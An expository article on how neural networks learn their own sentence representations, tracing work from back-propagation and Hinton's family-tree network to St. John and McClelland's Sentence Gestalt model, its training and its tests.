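# Sentence representations that a network learns for itself, and how their contents are read

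## Learned and stipulated representations: the background

A sentence representation in a neural network is the pattern of numbers that the network holds after taking in a sentence and uses to produce its output, such as an answer, a translation or the next word. A designer can stipulate the representation by fixing the pattern's format and meaning before training begins. Alternatively, the network can learn its own representation by training on a task, such as answering questions about who did what to whom. The clearest early example of a learned sentence representation comes from the Sentence Gestalt model, which Mark St. John and James McClelland built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Learned representations have since largely replaced stipulated ones, but their contents are harder to determine because nobody specified them, so anyone who wants to know what they contain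 has to investigate the trained network.

### Units, weights and back-propagation

A neural network consists of many simple processing units. Each unit has an activation, which in the early models is a number between 0 and 1. Connections run from unit to unit, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly the sender's activation raises or lowers the receiver's. Learning consists of changing the weights.

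*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the computation that a unit performs. The unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias, which raises or lowers the total whatever the input. It then passes the total, x, through the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives an activation between 0 and 1. For example, a unit might have three inputs with activations of 1, 0 and 1, weights of 2.0, −1.0 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.5. The total is 2.0 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives an activation of about 0.73. If the second input also had an activation of 1, the total would drop to 0 and the unit's activation to 0.5.

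The designer decides what the input units stand for and what the output units should show. Between them lie one or more layers of hidden units, whose activity no one specifies directly. Some tasks are impossible without hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the left half of a row of six on-or-off inputs mirrors the right half. No single input is evidence either way, so adding up the separate inputs cannot answer the question. With two hidden units, the network learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. The experimenters had not built in its solution, which was to give mirrored positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so that a symmetrical pattern sums to exactly zero at each hidden unit.

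Hidden units are hard to train because they have no correct activation to compare with the actual one. Back-propagation solves this problem by calculating how each connection contributed to the output error. Suppose the unit in the numerical example is an output unit and should have had an activation of 1. Its activation of 0.73 is too low by 0.27. The slope of the logistic function at that point is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, so the error (half the squared difference) falls at a rate of 0.27 × 0.197, or about 0.053, as the total input rises. The first sender had an activation of 1, so the procedure raises the weight on its connection by an amount proportional to 0.053. The second sender had an activation of 0, so its weight did not affect the output and the procedure does not change it.

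If the first sender is a hidden unit, slightly more activation there would have reduced the error at a rate of 0.053 × 2.0, or about 0.11. If the hidden unit feeds several others, the procedure adds up the rates for all of them. It then uses the result, as it used the output unit's gap of 0.27, to calculate the changes to the weights one layer further down, and so on back to the input. Over many repetitions, the hidden units come to respond to whatever helps to reduce the error. Rumelhart and colleagues add that the procedure, in that form, is not a plausible model of how brains learn.

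### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

Local and distributed codes differ in what happens when the network learns something new, such as that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, the change affects the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit as it was, unless the designer adds some further mechanism. With a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas can share active units, so changing those units' connections also changes the network's predictions about gorillas. The network therefore generalizes without an added mechanism, provided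 that similar things have similar patterns. When the things are unrelated, the same spillover is interference. Another advantage of a local code is that its builder knows what each part stands for, which is not true of a distributed code.

Sentences pose a further problem because they give several things different roles. If the patterns for "busdriver" and "fireman" are simply both present on the same units, nothing records who hit whom. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem and illustrate it with dots on a plane. One group of units encodes the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. Two dots at once activate two units in each group, and the activity does not show which horizontal value goes with which vertical one.

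A unit that becomes active only for a particular combination of horizontal and vertical values preserves their pairing. But this conjunctive coding needs many units. With one unit for every combination, accuracy grows only as the kth root of the number of units in k dimensions, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the units in two dimensions and a million times the units in six. Hinton and colleagues concluded that it is hard to say in advance which combinations a task will need, and that a learning procedure that finds them would be better.

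### Sentence codes designed by hand

In 1981, Geoffrey Hinton proposed a way to represent a whole proposition in a distributed code. Each role, such as agent, relation or patient, has its own group of units, and the pattern in that group represents whatever fills the role. A single unit then stands for a role combined with a feature of its filler; one unit might be active if and only if the agent is male. The sum of these role–filler patterns represents the proposition. As a result, John the agent and John the patient have quite different patterns, and the system needs extra machinery to translate both into a common pattern for John. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) defends this duplication because retrieval often requires it. Finding the propositions in which John is the agent requires the cue John-as-agent, since the separate cues "John" and "an agent"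 also fit propositions in which someone else acts on John.

In the same year, McClelland and Kawamoto's *Mechanisms of Sentence Processing* applied the idea to English sentences. Their model takes in a verb and up to three noun phrases and assigns each noun phrase the role of agent, patient, instrument or modifier. The task is hard because the first noun can be the agent ("The boy broke the window"), the instrument ("The rock broke the window") or the patient ("The window broke"). They described every word by hand-chosen features. Nouns have values for properties such as softness, volume and breakability, and verbs for properties such as whether there is a doer and what touches what. Each role has a grid of output units, with a row for each feature of the verb and a column for each feature of the noun, except that the modifier grid pairs the features of two nouns. One unit might stand for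 "the verb involves a doer, and the agent is human".

The model correctly treated the dog in "The dog broke the plate" as agent and the hammer in "The hammer broke the vase" as instrument, though it had seen neither sentence in training. After 50 passes through the training sentences, it turned on an average of about 85 of the roughly 100 output units that should have been on, and wrongly turned on about 15 of the other 2,400. However, it learned only the mapping from one stipulated code to another. McClelland and Kawamoto admit that some of their feature assignments were arbitrary and gave words features that did not fit them, and that the verb features often had direct implications for the roles. They say they would have preferred a model that built its own features by back-propagation.

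The approach scales poorly because the output layer grows quickly. Each grid has 25 rows and 25 columns, or 625 units, so the four roles take 2,500 units, which cover about thirty nouns and four verbs in single-clause sentences. Doubling the number of features for both nouns and verbs quadruples the count to 10,000, and 200 features of each kind would need 160,000 units. Even then, each unit joins only one verb feature to one noun feature. If the right reading depends on the verb, agent and patient together, a unit is needed for every triple of features, which means 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 units at the original size and eight million at 200 features. Most of these units are inactive at any moment. By Hinton and colleagues' formula, a unit that is active 4 per cent of the time, as here, conveys about a quarter of a bit, compared with a full bit for one that is active half the time.

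In 1987, McClelland and St. John built another conjunctive code, this time to hold several sentences at once. St. John and McClelland (1988) then wrote, in *Learning and Applying Contextual Constraints in Sentence Comprehension*, that the a priori sentence representation of these earlier models was cumbersome and had "proved unworkable". The complaint is about scale, since the 1986 model had met its goals on its own small vocabulary. They reasoned that a trainable hidden layer need only form the combinations that turn out to be useful, and that it could also form ones the designers had not provided for, such as combinations of one noun's features with another's. The recent success of back-propagation in learning internal codes encouraged them to try this, and they cite, among other examples, a small network of Hinton's that learned about two families.

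### The family-tree network

Hinton's earlier distributed codes, like everyone else's, generalized well only because the experimenter had chosen similar patterns for similar things. The family-tree network tested whether training could produce such patterns instead.

The domain is two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Twelve relationship words (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) connect the people, and Hinton counts 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt ...". The network receives a person and a relationship and has to activate every person who completes the fact. Since Colin has two aunts, two output units should turn on.

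Input and output both use a local code, with one unit per person or relationship. This code was chosen deliberately because it makes every pair of people equally similar, so the input contains no information about who is old, who is Italian or who is related to whom. The 24 person units feed a hidden group of only 6, which is too few for the network to keep a separate hidden unit for each person. The 12 relationship units feed a separate group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, then a layer of 6, and finally the 24 output units.

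Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps, after which it answered all 100 correctly, and then tested it on the other four. He trained and tested it twice, from different random starting weights. One run got all four right and the other got three. (The account of the same network by Rumelhart and colleagues mentions only the four correct answers.) Eight attempts at four distinct questions is a very small test, but lucky guessing is not a serious explanation, since a correct answer required the right one of 24 output units to exceed 0.5 and all the others to stay below it. The network also could not have succeeded by associating people directly with people, because in each held-out fact the person in the question had never appeared in training together with the person in the answer.

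Hinton looked at the weights from the 24 person units to the 6 hidden units to see what the hidden units responded to. He had made this easier by shrinking every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. One unit distinguished the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third tracked which branch of the family a person belonged to. None of these features appears in the training facts. Most of the units did not respond to nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the corresponding position, and what the network learned about one tree carried over to the other. Because of this sharing, the output unit for the answer's counterpart in the other family was also slightly active in every held-out test case.

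No unit encoded the sex of the person in the question, which surprised Hinton at first. His explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman, whoever's aunt she is), so the sex of the person asked about is redundant. One of the six relationship units served only to predict the sex of the answer. He suggests that there would have been more pressure to encode the first person's sex if the list had included "spouse". This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to read a learned code, because it shows that a network does not always encode the features a person would name first, and that the features it does encode depend on the training task.

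### Carrying information and using it

Hinton prefers to specify the set of people for whom a unit is active rather than say that the unit "means" old. This avoids what he calls awkward questions about whether the network really understands age. His caution points to a distinction that is easy to miss, between what information a pattern carries and what the network does with it.

Information can be decodable, meaning that a suitable reader can recover it from the network's activity, without being easy for the network to use. Suppose a designer gives each of the 24 people a different random pattern. Age is then decodable, because anyone with a list of the patterns can look up a person's age. But no unit groups the old people together, and the network has no simple way to apply a rule such as "the husband of an old person is old" to someone new. Information counts as used here when it affects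 the network's own answers. For the generation unit in the family-tree network, the evidence of use is fairly good but indirect, since the unit's weights did not shrink away under the constant shrinking and the network answered new questions correctly. An experimenter could test this directly by setting that unit to a different value and checking whether the answer moves to another generation. Hinton's paper does not report such an intervention.

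The same two questions arise on a far larger scale with current models. Sentence encoders, which power much of today's search by meaning, turn each sentence into a single sentence vector, typically several hundred numbers or more, and are trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. Transformer language models, the kind behind chatbots, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate vector for every token at every layer. Information about a sentence is therefore spread over many token positions and layers, and no single vector need contain all of it. These models learn mainly by predicting text, usually the next token, and are then trained further to make their answers useful. For both kinds of model, the designers choose the architecture, the vector size and the training task, but training determines what the numbers stand for.

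## How the Sentence Gestalt model learns its own sentence code

The Sentence Gestalt model learns a code for whole sentences, whereas the family-tree network learned codes for single people. The family-tree network always received one person and one relationship, but the Sentence Gestalt model receives sentences of varying length, one phrase at a time. St. John and McClelland therefore feed the network's current representation of the sentence back in with each new phrase, so that the network can revise it. They call this representation the sentence gestalt because it combines all the information from the sentence in one pattern.

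Like any hidden layer, the gestalt has no correct pattern to train towards, but the designers know which event each training sentence describes. They added a read-out network that combines the gestalt with a question about the event to produce an answer, and trained the whole system on the errors in its answers. In *Sentence Comprehension*, McClelland, St. John and Taraban (1989) defend this approach by arguing that a representation only needs to be a sufficient basis for the tasks at hand. They contrast it with what they call the classical view, in which comprehension means using rules to assemble word meanings into a structured proposition.

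### Building the gestalt from phrases

The model takes in single-clause sentences that the designers have already divided into phrases. A phrase is a simple noun phrase, a prepositional phrase, or a verb, with "was" in front of it if the sentence is passive. The input layer has one unit for each of 51 words and another for "was". (McClelland and colleagues give 58 words, apparently because they count the seven ambiguous words twice.) Four more units mark the phrase's position: before the verb, at the verb, immediately after it, or later. The model receives "The ball was hit by someone with the bat in the park" as five phrases. The last two, "with bat" and "in park", have the same position marker. The input code leaves out articles and treats every noun as singular and definite.

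St. John and McClelland (1988), in *Applying Contextual Constraints in Sentence Comprehension*, a conference paper on the same model, give the gestalt 100 units. All of them start a sentence at zero. When a phrase arrives, the network copies the current gestalt into a separate group of 100 units and computes a new gestalt from the copy and the phrase together. Let p stand for the activations of the phrase units, g_old for the copied gestalt, h for a layer of hidden units and f for the logistic function. The computation has two steps:

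h = f(W p + V g_old)

g_new = f(U h)

W, V and U are tables of weights. "W p" stands for the weighted sums that the hidden units receive from the phrase, and "V g_old" stands for the weighted sums they receive from the copied gestalt. The network uses the same three tables for every phrase of every sentence.

The hidden layer lets the network respond to combinations of old and new information. After the first phrase of "The busdriver was kissed by the teacher", the busdriver is probably the agent. "Was kissed" should then make him the patient, but neither phrase shows this by itself. The network has to combine the two, much as the symmetry network had to combine the two halves of its input.

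Once the new gestalt replaces the old one, the network has no other record of the earlier phrases and cannot go back over them. At the end of the sentence, any information it still has about the busdriver must be in the gestalt's 100 numbers.

### Getting answers out

A query consists of half of a role–filler pair. It can name a role, as in "who is the agent?", or a filler, as in "what part did the teacher play?". A single query unit turns on to represent it. The read-out network combines the query, q, with the gestalt in another hidden layer, r, and that layer activates the output, o:

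r = f(R g_new + Q q)

o = f(S r)

The output shows the complete pair, whichever half the query supplied. It has 9 units for roles: agent, action, patient, instrument, co-agent, co-patient, location, adverb and recipient. Another 45 units stand for concepts, of which 28 are things, people or places, 14 are actions and 3 are manners of acting. The output also has 13 units for features such as "adult" and "female", and one for the passive voice. The input has one unit for the word "bat", but the output has separate units for the animal and the baseball bat, so the network must choose between them to answer correctly.

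This arrangement avoids much of the growth that made the earlier grids unworkable. McClelland and Kawamoto's model displayed all four of its roles at once and needed 2,500 output units to do so. Here the query selects one role-filler pair at a time, so the same 68 output units serve all nine roles. The network still has to represent the combinations of role and filler, but it can do so in whatever form the gestalt and the read-out weights develop.

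St. John and McClelland's report mentions a second output layer only in a footnote. When the network answered a query, this layer had to reproduce the phrase from the sentence that matched the pair. If the sentence said "someone" and the event involved the busdriver, the main output had to show the busdriver and the second layer had to show "someone". Training therefore pushed the gestalt to preserve a sentence's wording as well as its meaning. Two sentences about the same event should have different gestalts if one says "the adult" where the other says "the teacher". This training is at least one explanation for any evidence of wording in the gestalt.

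### The training world

A program generates each training sentence together with the event it describes. It uses templates that St. John and McClelland call sentence-frames, one for each of the 14 actions, plus four for the passive forms of "kissed", "shot", "hit" and "gave". The program picks a frame at random, then fills the roles in turn, and each choice changes the probabilities of the later ones.

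The frame for "hit" shows how much structure this creates. Four people can do the hitting, with equal probability. If the program picks the busdriver, he hits a ball with probability 0.40, a shed with 0.25, the pitcher with 0.25 and a bat (the animal) with 0.10. He hits the ball in the park and the animal in the shed, using a baseball bat in both cases. The program then generates a description of the event. It uses the word "busdriver" 70 per cent of the time and a vaguer word, such as "adult", otherwise. It mentions the location half the time and the instrument half the time.

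Sentences can therefore be vague or incomplete, but the event paired with each one is always specific and complete. Words can also be ambiguous. Of the seven ambiguous words, two have two verb meanings (as in throwing a ball and throwing a party), three have two noun meanings, and "shed" and "rose" can each be a verb or a noun. Context often resolves the ambiguity. "The pitcher hit the bat with the bat" contains three ambiguous nouns, but only one event in the frame fits it, because jugs do not hit things and animals are not used to hit things.

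The frames can produce 120 events and 22,645 sentence–event pairs, or about 189 sentences per event. The most common event occurs in 5.5% of trials and the rarest in 0.09%.

After every phrase, the network receives the full set of queries about the event, with a role query and a filler query for each role–filler pair. An event with six pairs produces twelve queries per phrase, or 36 over a three-phrase sentence. Most of the queries asked after the first phrase concern things the sentence has not yet mentioned and may never mention. The network cannot answer these with certainty, but training adjusts it to extract whatever information each phrase gives about the whole event. McClelland and colleagues compare this to a learner who has just watched something happen and then hears someone describe it.

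The training data don't show which phrase goes with which part of the event. Psychologists call the resulting problem bootstrapping. Suppose a child sees a boy kissing a girl and hears "The boy is kissing the girl". If she knows either the syntax or the nouns, she can work out the other. If she knows neither, she can't work out either from this one example, because "boy" might mean girl and the object might come first.

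The model's solution is statistical. Whenever "soup" occurs in a sentence, there is soup in the event, while the agent and the place may vary. The weight changes linking the word to the soup unit therefore accumulate, while those linking it to the teacher or the kitchen partly cancel out. In the training events, people eat soup only with a spoon, so "soup" becomes evidence for a spoon in the same way. St. John and McClelland accept that each phrase therefore works as a clue to the whole event rather than as a label for one part of it.

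St. John and McClelland also present this as an answer to Naigles, Gleitman and Gleitman, who argued in 1987 that learning the mapping from statistics alone would require unrealistic amounts of storage. The network meets that objection because it does not store its examples and only uses each one to adjust its weights. But a child encounters far more sentences, which are far more complex and not already divided into phrases, and they do not claim that the model has solved the child's problem.

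### Why the activations should match probabilities

Many queries have more than one reasonable answer. After "The busdriver ate", the patient might be steak or soup. McClelland and colleagues give the probabilities as 0.875 and 0.125. (St. John and McClelland likewise put the odds at seven to one, although elsewhere they describe "the busdriver ate" as only 70 per cent reliable as a predictor of steak.) The aim is for each output unit to have an activation equal to the probability that it should be on. To achieve this, St. John and McClelland measure the error with a formula called cross-entropy:

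C = −Σ_j [T_j log₂ A_j + (1 − T_j) log₂(1 − A_j)]

A_j is the activation of output unit j, and T_j is its target, which is 1 if the unit should be on and 0 if it should be off. Σ_j adds up the losses of all the output units. If a unit should be on, the second term is zero and the loss is −log₂ A_j, which is zero at full activation and grows without limit as the activation approaches zero. If the unit should be off, the loss is −log₂(1 − A_j). The logarithms are to base 2, so the loss is in bits.

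Now take a single unit, such as the one for steak, in a situation where it should be on in a proportion p of cases. The network has the same information each time, so it gives the unit the same activation, a, each time. The average cost is

E(a) = −p log₂ a − (1 − p) log₂(1 − a)

To find the lowest point, take the derivative with respect to a:

E′(a) = (1/ln 2) × [−p/a + (1 − p)/(1 − a)] = (a − p) / [a(1 − a) ln 2]

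The denominator is positive for every activation between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on a − p. The cost falls as long as a is below p and rises once a is above it, so its only minimum is at a = p. For the busdriver's steak, where p is 0.875, the costs are as follows.

| Activation of the steak unit | Cost if he eats steak (bits) | Cost if he eats soup (bits) | Average cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
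| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.875 | 0.19 | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.84 |

An activation of 0.99 gives a slightly lower error than 0.875 when he eats steak, but a much higher error on the occasions when he eats soup, so its average error is higher. Even at the best activation, the average error stays above zero because the first two phrases do not determine what he ate.

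The target for steak is 1 or 0 on each trial, never 0.875, and the network learns the probability from the balance between steak and soup trials. The slope of the cost has a(1 − a) in its denominator, where a is the unit's activation. This cancels when multiplied by the slope of the logistic function, which is also a(1 − a). The effect of the unit's total input on the cost is therefore proportional to a − t, the difference between activation and target. At an activation of 0.875, each steak trial pushes the total input up in proportion to 0.125, and each soup trial pushes it down in proportion to 0.875. There are seven steak trials for every soup trial, and 7 × 0.125 = 0.875, so the pushes cancel.

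The squared error in the earlier worked example has its minimum at the same place as cross-entropy, but cross-entropy corrects confident mistakes much faster. If the steak unit has an activation of 0.99 and the busdriver eats soup, the correction under cross-entropy is proportional to 0.99. Under squared error, the correction is also multiplied by the slope of the logistic function, 0.99 × 0.01, which makes it about a hundred times weaker.

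The derivation describes where the minimum lies, but a trained network may not have reached it. When St. John and McClelland tested sentences with two equally good readings, the network typically activated one more strongly than the other. They attributed this to recent training examples and found that one to three more trials with the weaker reading evened out the activations. The logistic function makes such drift likely, because its slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. The same small change in the weights thus moves a unit at 0.5 roughly 25 times as far as a unit at 0.99. Intermediate activations are therefore only approximate measures of the probabilities.

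### How the error reaches the gestalt

Back-propagation carries the error from the answers back through the read-out network. Suppose that, partway through training, the network has processed "The busdriver" and receives the query "agent", and the correct answer is the busdriver. The busdriver unit has an activation of 0.3 when it should have 1, and the teacher unit has 0.4 when it should have 0. The errors, activation minus target (A − T), are −0.7 and 0.4.

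Now take a hidden unit in the read-out network with a weight of 1.0 to the busdriver unit and −0.5 to the teacher unit. Multiplying each gap by its weight and adding gives −0.7 − 0.2 = −0.9. The minus sign means that more activation in this hidden unit would reduce the cost. If its current activation is 0.5, the slope of the logistic function there is 0.25, and the figure for its total input is −0.225. A gestalt unit with a weight of 2.0 to this hidden unit then receives −0.45. (All these figures leave out the constant 1/ln 2, which only rescales them.)

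The procedure adds up such figures over all the queries and every hidden unit that the gestalt unit feeds. If the total is still negative, the gestalt unit should be more active after "The busdriver". The procedure then changes the weights in the first half of the network accordingly, including those from the "busdriver" input unit. When a sentence begins with "The teacher" and the teacher is the agent, the errors have the opposite signs, so the same gestalt unit should be less active. Over many sentences, the gestalts for the two beginnings become more different because the network has to answer the queries differently. The read-out weights change at the same time, so the two halves of the network develop the code together.

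St. John and McClelland add up the weight changes from 60 sentences before applying them, which evens out some of the chance variation in the randomly generated sentences. The weights start at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. The learning rate, which scales each change, is 0.0005, and a momentum setting of 0.9 adds nine-tenths of the previous change to each new one. They did not try to find the best settings. They first stopped to evaluate the network after 330,000 sentences (5,500 weight updates), when it had begun to process the passive sentences correctly. By then the rarest event had appeared about 300 times. Some results come from a longer run of 630,000 sentences.

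Frequent patterns have an advantage early in training. In a sentence where the busdriver eats soup, the beginning favours steak and the last word favours soup. The last word is perfectly reliable, but the combination of busdriver and soup is rare, so at first the network can answer "steak" although the sentence contains "soup". With more training the reliable cue gains strength, and after 630,000 sentences the network answered correctly even in these rare cases.

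St. John and McClelland's derivation concerns the probability of an answer given the old gestalt, the latest phrase and the query. They wanted the probability given all the phrases so far. The two are the same only if the gestalt has kept everything relevant from the earlier phrases. Their results suggested that it had, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they have "no proof that it does".

The cost function gives some idea of how strong the pressure to keep information is. Suppose that after "The busdriver ate" the gestalt had kept only the fact that an adult was eating. McClelland and colleagues note that steak and soup are equally likely for "the adult", so the best activation for the steak unit would be 0.5. In sentences about the busdriver, the cost function for this unit would then average 1.00 bit instead of 0.54. Keeping track of which adult it was lowers that average by 0.46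 bits each time the question comes up. A distinction that matters in only one sentence in a thousand lowers it by at most a thousandth as much per sentence, so the network may learn it slowly or never.

The learning procedure treats the copy of the old gestalt as a fixed input, so it does not trace errors back to earlier phrases. For example, an error after the third phrase changes how the network combines that phrase with the old gestalt, but not by calculating how the coding of the first phrase contributed. The network still learns to keep information about the agent, because it has to answer questions about the agent after every phrase. If information becomes useful only later, the network gets no such direct training to store it when it first appears.

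### "The teacher ate the soup", phrase by phrase

All the gestalt units start at zero. The first phrase turns on the input units for "teacher" and for the position before the verb. In a trained network, the query "agent" then activates the teacher together with the features "person", "adult" and "female", which the input does not contain. A noun in this position is usually the agent because 14 of the 18 frames are active, though the sentence could still turn out to be passive. The query "action" weakly activates several things that the teacher does in the training world, because each has some probability and none is yet much more likely than the others.

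The second phrase turns on the units for "ate" and for the verb position, and turns off "teacher". The network combines this input with the copy of the first gestalt. The query "action" now activates eating. The query "agent" still activates the teacher, although the word is no longer in the input, so the answer must come from what the gestalt has retained. The query "patient" activates "food" and, more specifically, soup, even though the sentence has not yet mentioned any food, because teachers in this world usually eat soup.

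The third phrase, "soup", confirms the expectation, and the fillers for agent, action and patient are now all in place. The query "instrument" activates the spoon, which the sentence never mentions, so the network as a whole connects eating soup with spoons. The gestalt might already contain the spoon when the sentence ends, or it might contain only the eating and the soup, with the read-out network supplying the spoon when the query arrives. The answer is the same in both cases, and training reduces the error equally well in both.

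### What the designers still fixed

Training determined the gestalt, but St. John and McClelland set the input and output representations by hand. They chose the nine roles and 45 concepts and gave each its own unit, so the output is a local code. They say they did this for convenience and would expect both roles and concepts to have distributed codes in reality. They were particularly concerned about roles, because it is often hard to decide whether two roles are the same, let alone how many there are.

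The choice of output units limits what the network is trained to represent in the gestalt. McClelland and colleagues argue that word meanings shade into each other, against theories that list a fixed set of meanings for each word. For example, the ball in "The slugger hit the ball over the fence" is small, hard and white, while the one in "The baby rolled the ball to her daddy" is larger and softer. Their model, however, has one output unit for all spherical balls. The gestalt could in principle encode finer differences, but no query tests them, so they would develop only if they helped the network answer other queries. The queries also cover only the roles that an event actually has, so the network is not trained to leave a role empty.

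The event format also excludes most ordinary language. Each role can have only one filler and belongs to the sentence as a whole, which rules out embedded clauses such as "The teacher who ate the soup left", where the teacher takes part in two events. To represent these, a network would need triples that also specify which event or object a role belongs to. St. John and McClelland suggested that patterns like the gestalt could stand for the embedded parts, but they had not worked out how a network would learn them. They also paired each sentence with exactly one event. They expected that if several events occurred at once, the irrelevant ones would average out over many examples, but they did not model this.

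The designers cut the input sentences into phrases and marked each phrase's position relative to the verb. They had hoped the network could work out word order from the sequence alone. It could learn to do so, but only with great difficulty and much longer training. They suspect that representing the whole event as early as possible conflicts with keeping track of position. This would fit with the way the error calculation stops at the copy, since a phrase's position may matter only once a later phrase arrives. They also point out that networks trained to predict the next input had learned to keep track of position in simple artificial grammars. Bryant and Miikkulainen (2001), in *From Word Stream to Gestalt*, later revised the model to take in complex sentences as a stream of words, without brackets or other syntactic markup.

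## Testing the representation by asking it questions

Nobody specified what the sentence gestalt should look like, so McClelland and colleagues judge it by the answers the network gives. A system that has understood "The man stirred the coffee" should be able to answer who did the stirring, what he stirred and what he stirred it with. They are more interested in how the network forms the representation than in how it answers questions, but they need the answers to measure its success.

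This criterion depends heavily on the choice of queries and test sentences. A network can pass an easy test with a poor representation, or with no representation of the relevant fact at all. Researchers made the tests harder over the next thirty years, and the networks did much worse on some of them.

### Accuracy in the training world

St. John and McClelland first tested the model after 330,000 training sentences. They drew 100 sentence–event pairs at random, with rare pairs as likely to appear as common ones, and set aside 45 that had more than one possible reading. Each of the remaining 55 sentences contained at least one vague or ambiguous word but fitted only one event. At the end of each sentence they queried both halves of every role–filler pair that the sentence mentioned. They counted an error whenever an output unit that should have been on was less active than one that should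 have been off. This happened in 14 of 1,710 possible cases, or 0.8 per cent.

The 14 errors fell in eight sentences, so the network processed 47 of the 55 (85 per cent) without error. Most of the errors were close to the correct answer. In five sentences the network chose the wrong specific concept, or a wrong feature, for a vague word, and in two it replaced a clearly named thing with a similar one. Only one sentence, about someone hitting the pitcher, produced the wrong roles. In the longer run of 630,000 sentences, McClelland and colleagues also queried roles that the sentences had left out. On more than 99 per cent of these queries, every correct unit was more active than every incorrect one.

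These figures mostly measure performance on familiar material. The test pairs came from the same 22,645 pairs as the training data, so by 330,000 trials the network had seen each pair about 15 times on average. St. John and McClelland admit they had "not really assessed generalization" and that a reader might suspect the model had memorized the corpus.

St. John and McClelland also tested specific abilities with five sentences each, and the correct unit was the most active in every case. In one sentence, "The schoolgirl stirred the kool-aid with a spoon", the meanings of the words are enough to assign the roles, since kool-aid does not stir anything. The network still got such sentences right without the markers for each phrase's position. In another, "The busdriver was given the rose by the teacher", word meanings don't help, because in the training world these two people give each other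 roses equally often. The network has to combine word order with "was" and "by", so its correct answer is better evidence that the gestalt represents who did what.

The network also resolved the ambiguous words, including all three in "The pitcher hit the bat with the bat". Both the busdriver and the ball player hit bats in the training world, so the rest of that sentence fits either of them, but the word "pitcher" fits only the ball player.

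The network can sometimes infer only part of what a vague word refers to. After "The teacher kissed someone", it strongly activated "male" for the patient, because women in the training world kiss only men and boys. Its activations for the busdriver and the pitcher both stayed below 0.5, because the sentence does not distinguish between them. It also supplied a spoon for "The teacher ate the soup", but no particular food for "The schoolgirl ate", because she eats several foods.

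The network also filled roles that an event did not have. For "The busdriver drank the iced-tea", it activated a knife as the instrument, although drinking in this world involves no instrument. St. John and McClelland think this came from the many events in which the busdriver eats with a knife. The effect depended on how similar the event was to eating. For "The busdriver rose", which is much less like eating, the network activated no instrument. The training could not have corrected this kind of error, and the test of 55 sentences could not have revealed it, because neither included queries about roles that the event lacked.

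### "The adult ate the steak with daintiness"

McClelland and colleagues show how the network revises an answer as it processes one sentence. The adult's identity is uncertain at first, and three parts of the sentence provide evidence about it.

After "The adult", the query "agent" activates both the teacher and the busdriver, the only two adults in the training world, with a slight bias towards "male". The verb "ate" changes little, because the two adults appear equally often in sentences about eating. The word "steak" then shifts the answer towards the busdriver, who eats steak seven times out of eight. Steak and soup are equally common for adults overall, so the teacher must eat steak one time in eight, and the chance that an adult eating steak is the busdriver is seven in eight. The network also now predicts that he eats with gusto, as busdrivers do.

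The last phrase contradicts this interpretation. Only the teacher and the schoolgirl eat with daintiness, and the schoolgirl is not an adult, so the agent must be the teacher. The network partly reverses its answer without returning to the earlier phrases. The teacher and "female" end up more active than the busdriver and "male", which keep some activation. The activation of steak as the patient also drops considerably, although the sentence states that the adult ate steak.

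McClelland and colleagues call the weakened activation of steak a slight problem, but they see the remaining trace of maleness as a welcome example of context shading an interpretation, and compare it to the stereotype that real men don't eat quiche. Both are errors by the standard of the training procedure. The complete sentence fits only one agent and one patient, so the ideal activations are 1 for the teacher and steak and 0 for the busdriver. Steak is rarely eaten daintily in the training world, and what the network had learned about typical events weakened information given directly in the sentence.

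### The systematicity challenge

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks had no obvious way to explain a basic fact about language. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". This ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts is called systematicity. On the classical view, it follows from the form of the representation: both sentences consist of the same parts in different positions, so a system that can represent one has everything it needs to represent the other. A network that learned each sentence as an unanalysed whole would have no such ability. (Whether a network needs real parts inside its representation in order to be systematic is a separate dispute.)

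McClelland and colleagues replied with an experiment on a new set of sentences, built from ten people and ten actions, in which anyone could do anything to anyone. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 events, each with an active and a passive sentence. They trained the network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences and tested it on the other 250, chosen at random. A sentence counted as correct only if the right unit was the most active for each of the three queries (agent, action and patient). The network got 97 per cent of the test sentences right.

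However, because the held-out sentences were chosen at random, very little in the test was new. Each one's partner in the other voice had a 249/1,999 chance, or about one in eight, of also being held out. So for roughly 219 of the 250 sentences, the network had already trained on the same event in the other voice.

The pairings within each event were even more familiar. Each person performs each action in 20 sentences, with ten possible patients and two voices, and on average 17.5 of those 20 were in the training set. The same is true of each action-patient pair and each agent-patient pair. The chance that random selection removed all 20 sentences for a given pair is less than one in a billion billion. The network therefore never had to place a person in an unfamiliar role, or even with an unfamiliar verb.

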